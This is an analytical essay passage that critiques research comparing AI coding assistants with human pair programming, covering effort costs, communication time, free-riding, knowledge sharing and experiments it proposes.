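Effort needs the biggest change, because doubling the elapsed time makes no sense with an assistant. An assistant's time costs nothing in wages, but running the model costs money, so it makes sense to express both in the same currency:

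cost with an assistant = human time × hourly cost + computing cost

Suppose a developer's time costs $60 an hour. Working alone, she finishes a task in 100 minutes, which costs $100. With a human partner, the task takes 71 minutes, and their combined time costs $142. With a coding agent, it takes 80 minutes, including 30 she spends prompting and checking, and the model costs $3. The total is $33 if she does other useful work during the remaining 50 minutes and $83 if she waits. The human pair is the fastest option and the most expensive.

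The result therefore depends on what developers do while an agent is running, which a record of elapsed time doesn't show. The result should also include the time people later spend on repairs. When Ma and colleagues wrote their review, researchers suspected that Copilot caused unnecessary debugging, but nobody had measured the total effort involved. The review also cites evidence that Copilot's mistakes are easier to fix than people's, so counting defects could exaggerate the repair work.

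Role switching is harder to observe with an AI assistant than with a human partner. Human partners usually agree to swap, and an observer can see the keyboard change hands. With Copilot, a programmer may write a line, review a suggestion and start typing again within a few seconds. Some researchers have described Copilot as the driver and the programmer as the navigator, but Ma and colleagues point out that the programmer often has to take over as driver.

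Free-riding is also harder to notice when the partner is an AI. In a human pair, the partner who does all the work may resent it and complain to a teacher. An assistant won't complain, and a student who leaves everything to it may get an excellent mark. Testing each student alone would reveal the problem in both cases.

An AI partner also makes some experiments easier. Researchers can't vary a human partner's skill alone, because people also differ in personality, confidence and how they explain things. Ma and colleagues suggest adjusting an assistant's skill or manner to suit the user. Researchers could instead assign different versions at random, for example by giving half the students an assistant that solves problems and the other half one that only criticises their solutions. This would start to fill the blank rows in Ma and colleagues' table.

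### The third of the time spent communicating

Ma and colleagues compared the time people spend communicating with human and AI partners. Professional pairs spend about a third of a session mainly communicating. In the study by Mozannar and colleagues, programmers spent 22.4% of their time checking Copilot's suggestions and 11.6% writing prompts, a total of 34%. Ma and colleagues call this third "analogous" and suggest that checking suggestions may help programmers in a way similar to explaining their reasoning aloud.

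The two figures match only because of which activities Ma and colleagues added up. Waiting for Copilot and editing its suggestions are also part of working with it, and including them would raise the total to about half. Counting only prompting, the one activity in which the programmer tells Copilot something, would lower it to 12%.

Checking a suggestion is also more like reviewing code than talking. A navigator who silently reads the driver's code does something similar, but an observer wouldn't record it as conversation. The participants and methods differed too. The figure for human pairs comes from professionals, while the Copilot users worked on tasks of up to 20 minutes and labelled their own activities.

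Even if the activities were equivalent, the same share of a session would represent different amounts of human time. In an hour, a pair that communicates for 20 minutes uses 40 person-minutes, while one person working with an assistant who spends 20 minutes on prompts and checks uses 20. The match between the two one-third shares is therefore best treated as a coincidence.

What people communicate is more informative than how long they spend communicating. Researchers could apply the categories used to study pair programming, such as completing or criticising a partner's idea, to both spoken conversations and chat logs. They would still have to ask people working with an assistant to think aloud, or they would miss the reasoning that two human partners would say to each other.

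### Is an assistant a pair programmer?

Some researchers think the comparison with pair programming is misleading. Sarkar and colleagues, quoted by Ma and colleagues, regard programming with an LLM as "a new way of programming with its own distinct properties and challenges". In their view, the person alone is responsible for understanding each statement in the code. In a human pair, either partner can notice that the other has misunderstood something, and both can be held responsible for the result.

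Böckeler (2023), in *Coding assistants do not replace pair programming*, objects for a different reason. She works at Thoughtworks, which has long promoted pairing, and published the article on Martin Fowler's website. She accepts that an assistant can explain a technology or help someone who is stuck, but says this is only a small part of what pairing is for. In her view, pairing improves the whole team and not just one programmer. Partners share a project's history and unwritten knowledge, they learn to give and receive feedback, and the team comes to own the code collectively.

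Böckeler was writing about the completion tools and chatbots of 2023. Current agents can search a whole project and read its documentation, which gives them much more of its history. But Wynne makes a similar point about agents in *Pair Programming in the Age of Agents*. Developers know which compromises in the code they plan to fix later, but an agent has this information only if someone writes it down. For this reason, Wynne has started to find written records of design decisions more useful. He also misses having a partner who notices when it's time for a break, since his agent ends almost every reply with a question that prompts him to continue.

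Ma and colleagues reply that they use the term "pair programming" for convenience, because the person and the AI work on the same task on the same device. They argue that the comparison still helps find ways to improve AI tools. This is a reasonable defence of shared measures, because a team can compare a human reviewer with an automatic checker by counting the defects each finds, without believing that they do the same job.

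The defence holds only if the comparison includes the benefits that matter to the team. Tests passed and time taken measure what an assistant does best, but they leave out nearly everything on Böckeler's list. A manager who used only those two measures might replace pairing with assistants and find a year later that only one person understands each part of the product.

Researchers could measure some of the missing benefits by waiting a month, choosing a part of the project at random, and asking a developer other than its main author to fix a fault in it. If teams that pair do this faster than teams that work separately with agents, pairing has spread knowledge that the usual measures don't capture. If they don't, the claim about collective ownership would be weaker. Accountability is harder to test, but researchers could record how often someone other than the author notices a problem before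 release and takes responsibility for fixing it.

Developers can also use an assistant while working in pairs, as Böckeler recommends. In the study by Lyu and colleagues, the teams with both a human partner and an AI assistant had the highest median score. Students in these teams tended to ask the AI about syntax and each other about ideas. But some found that typing to a chatbot interrupted their conversation, and several teams divided the work between two screens. Gardella and colleagues warn that a very capable assistant could take control away from both students. For a software company, the most useful comparison would be between two developers who share one agent and two who each work with their own. Both pairs would work the same total hours, and a later check would show who understands the code.
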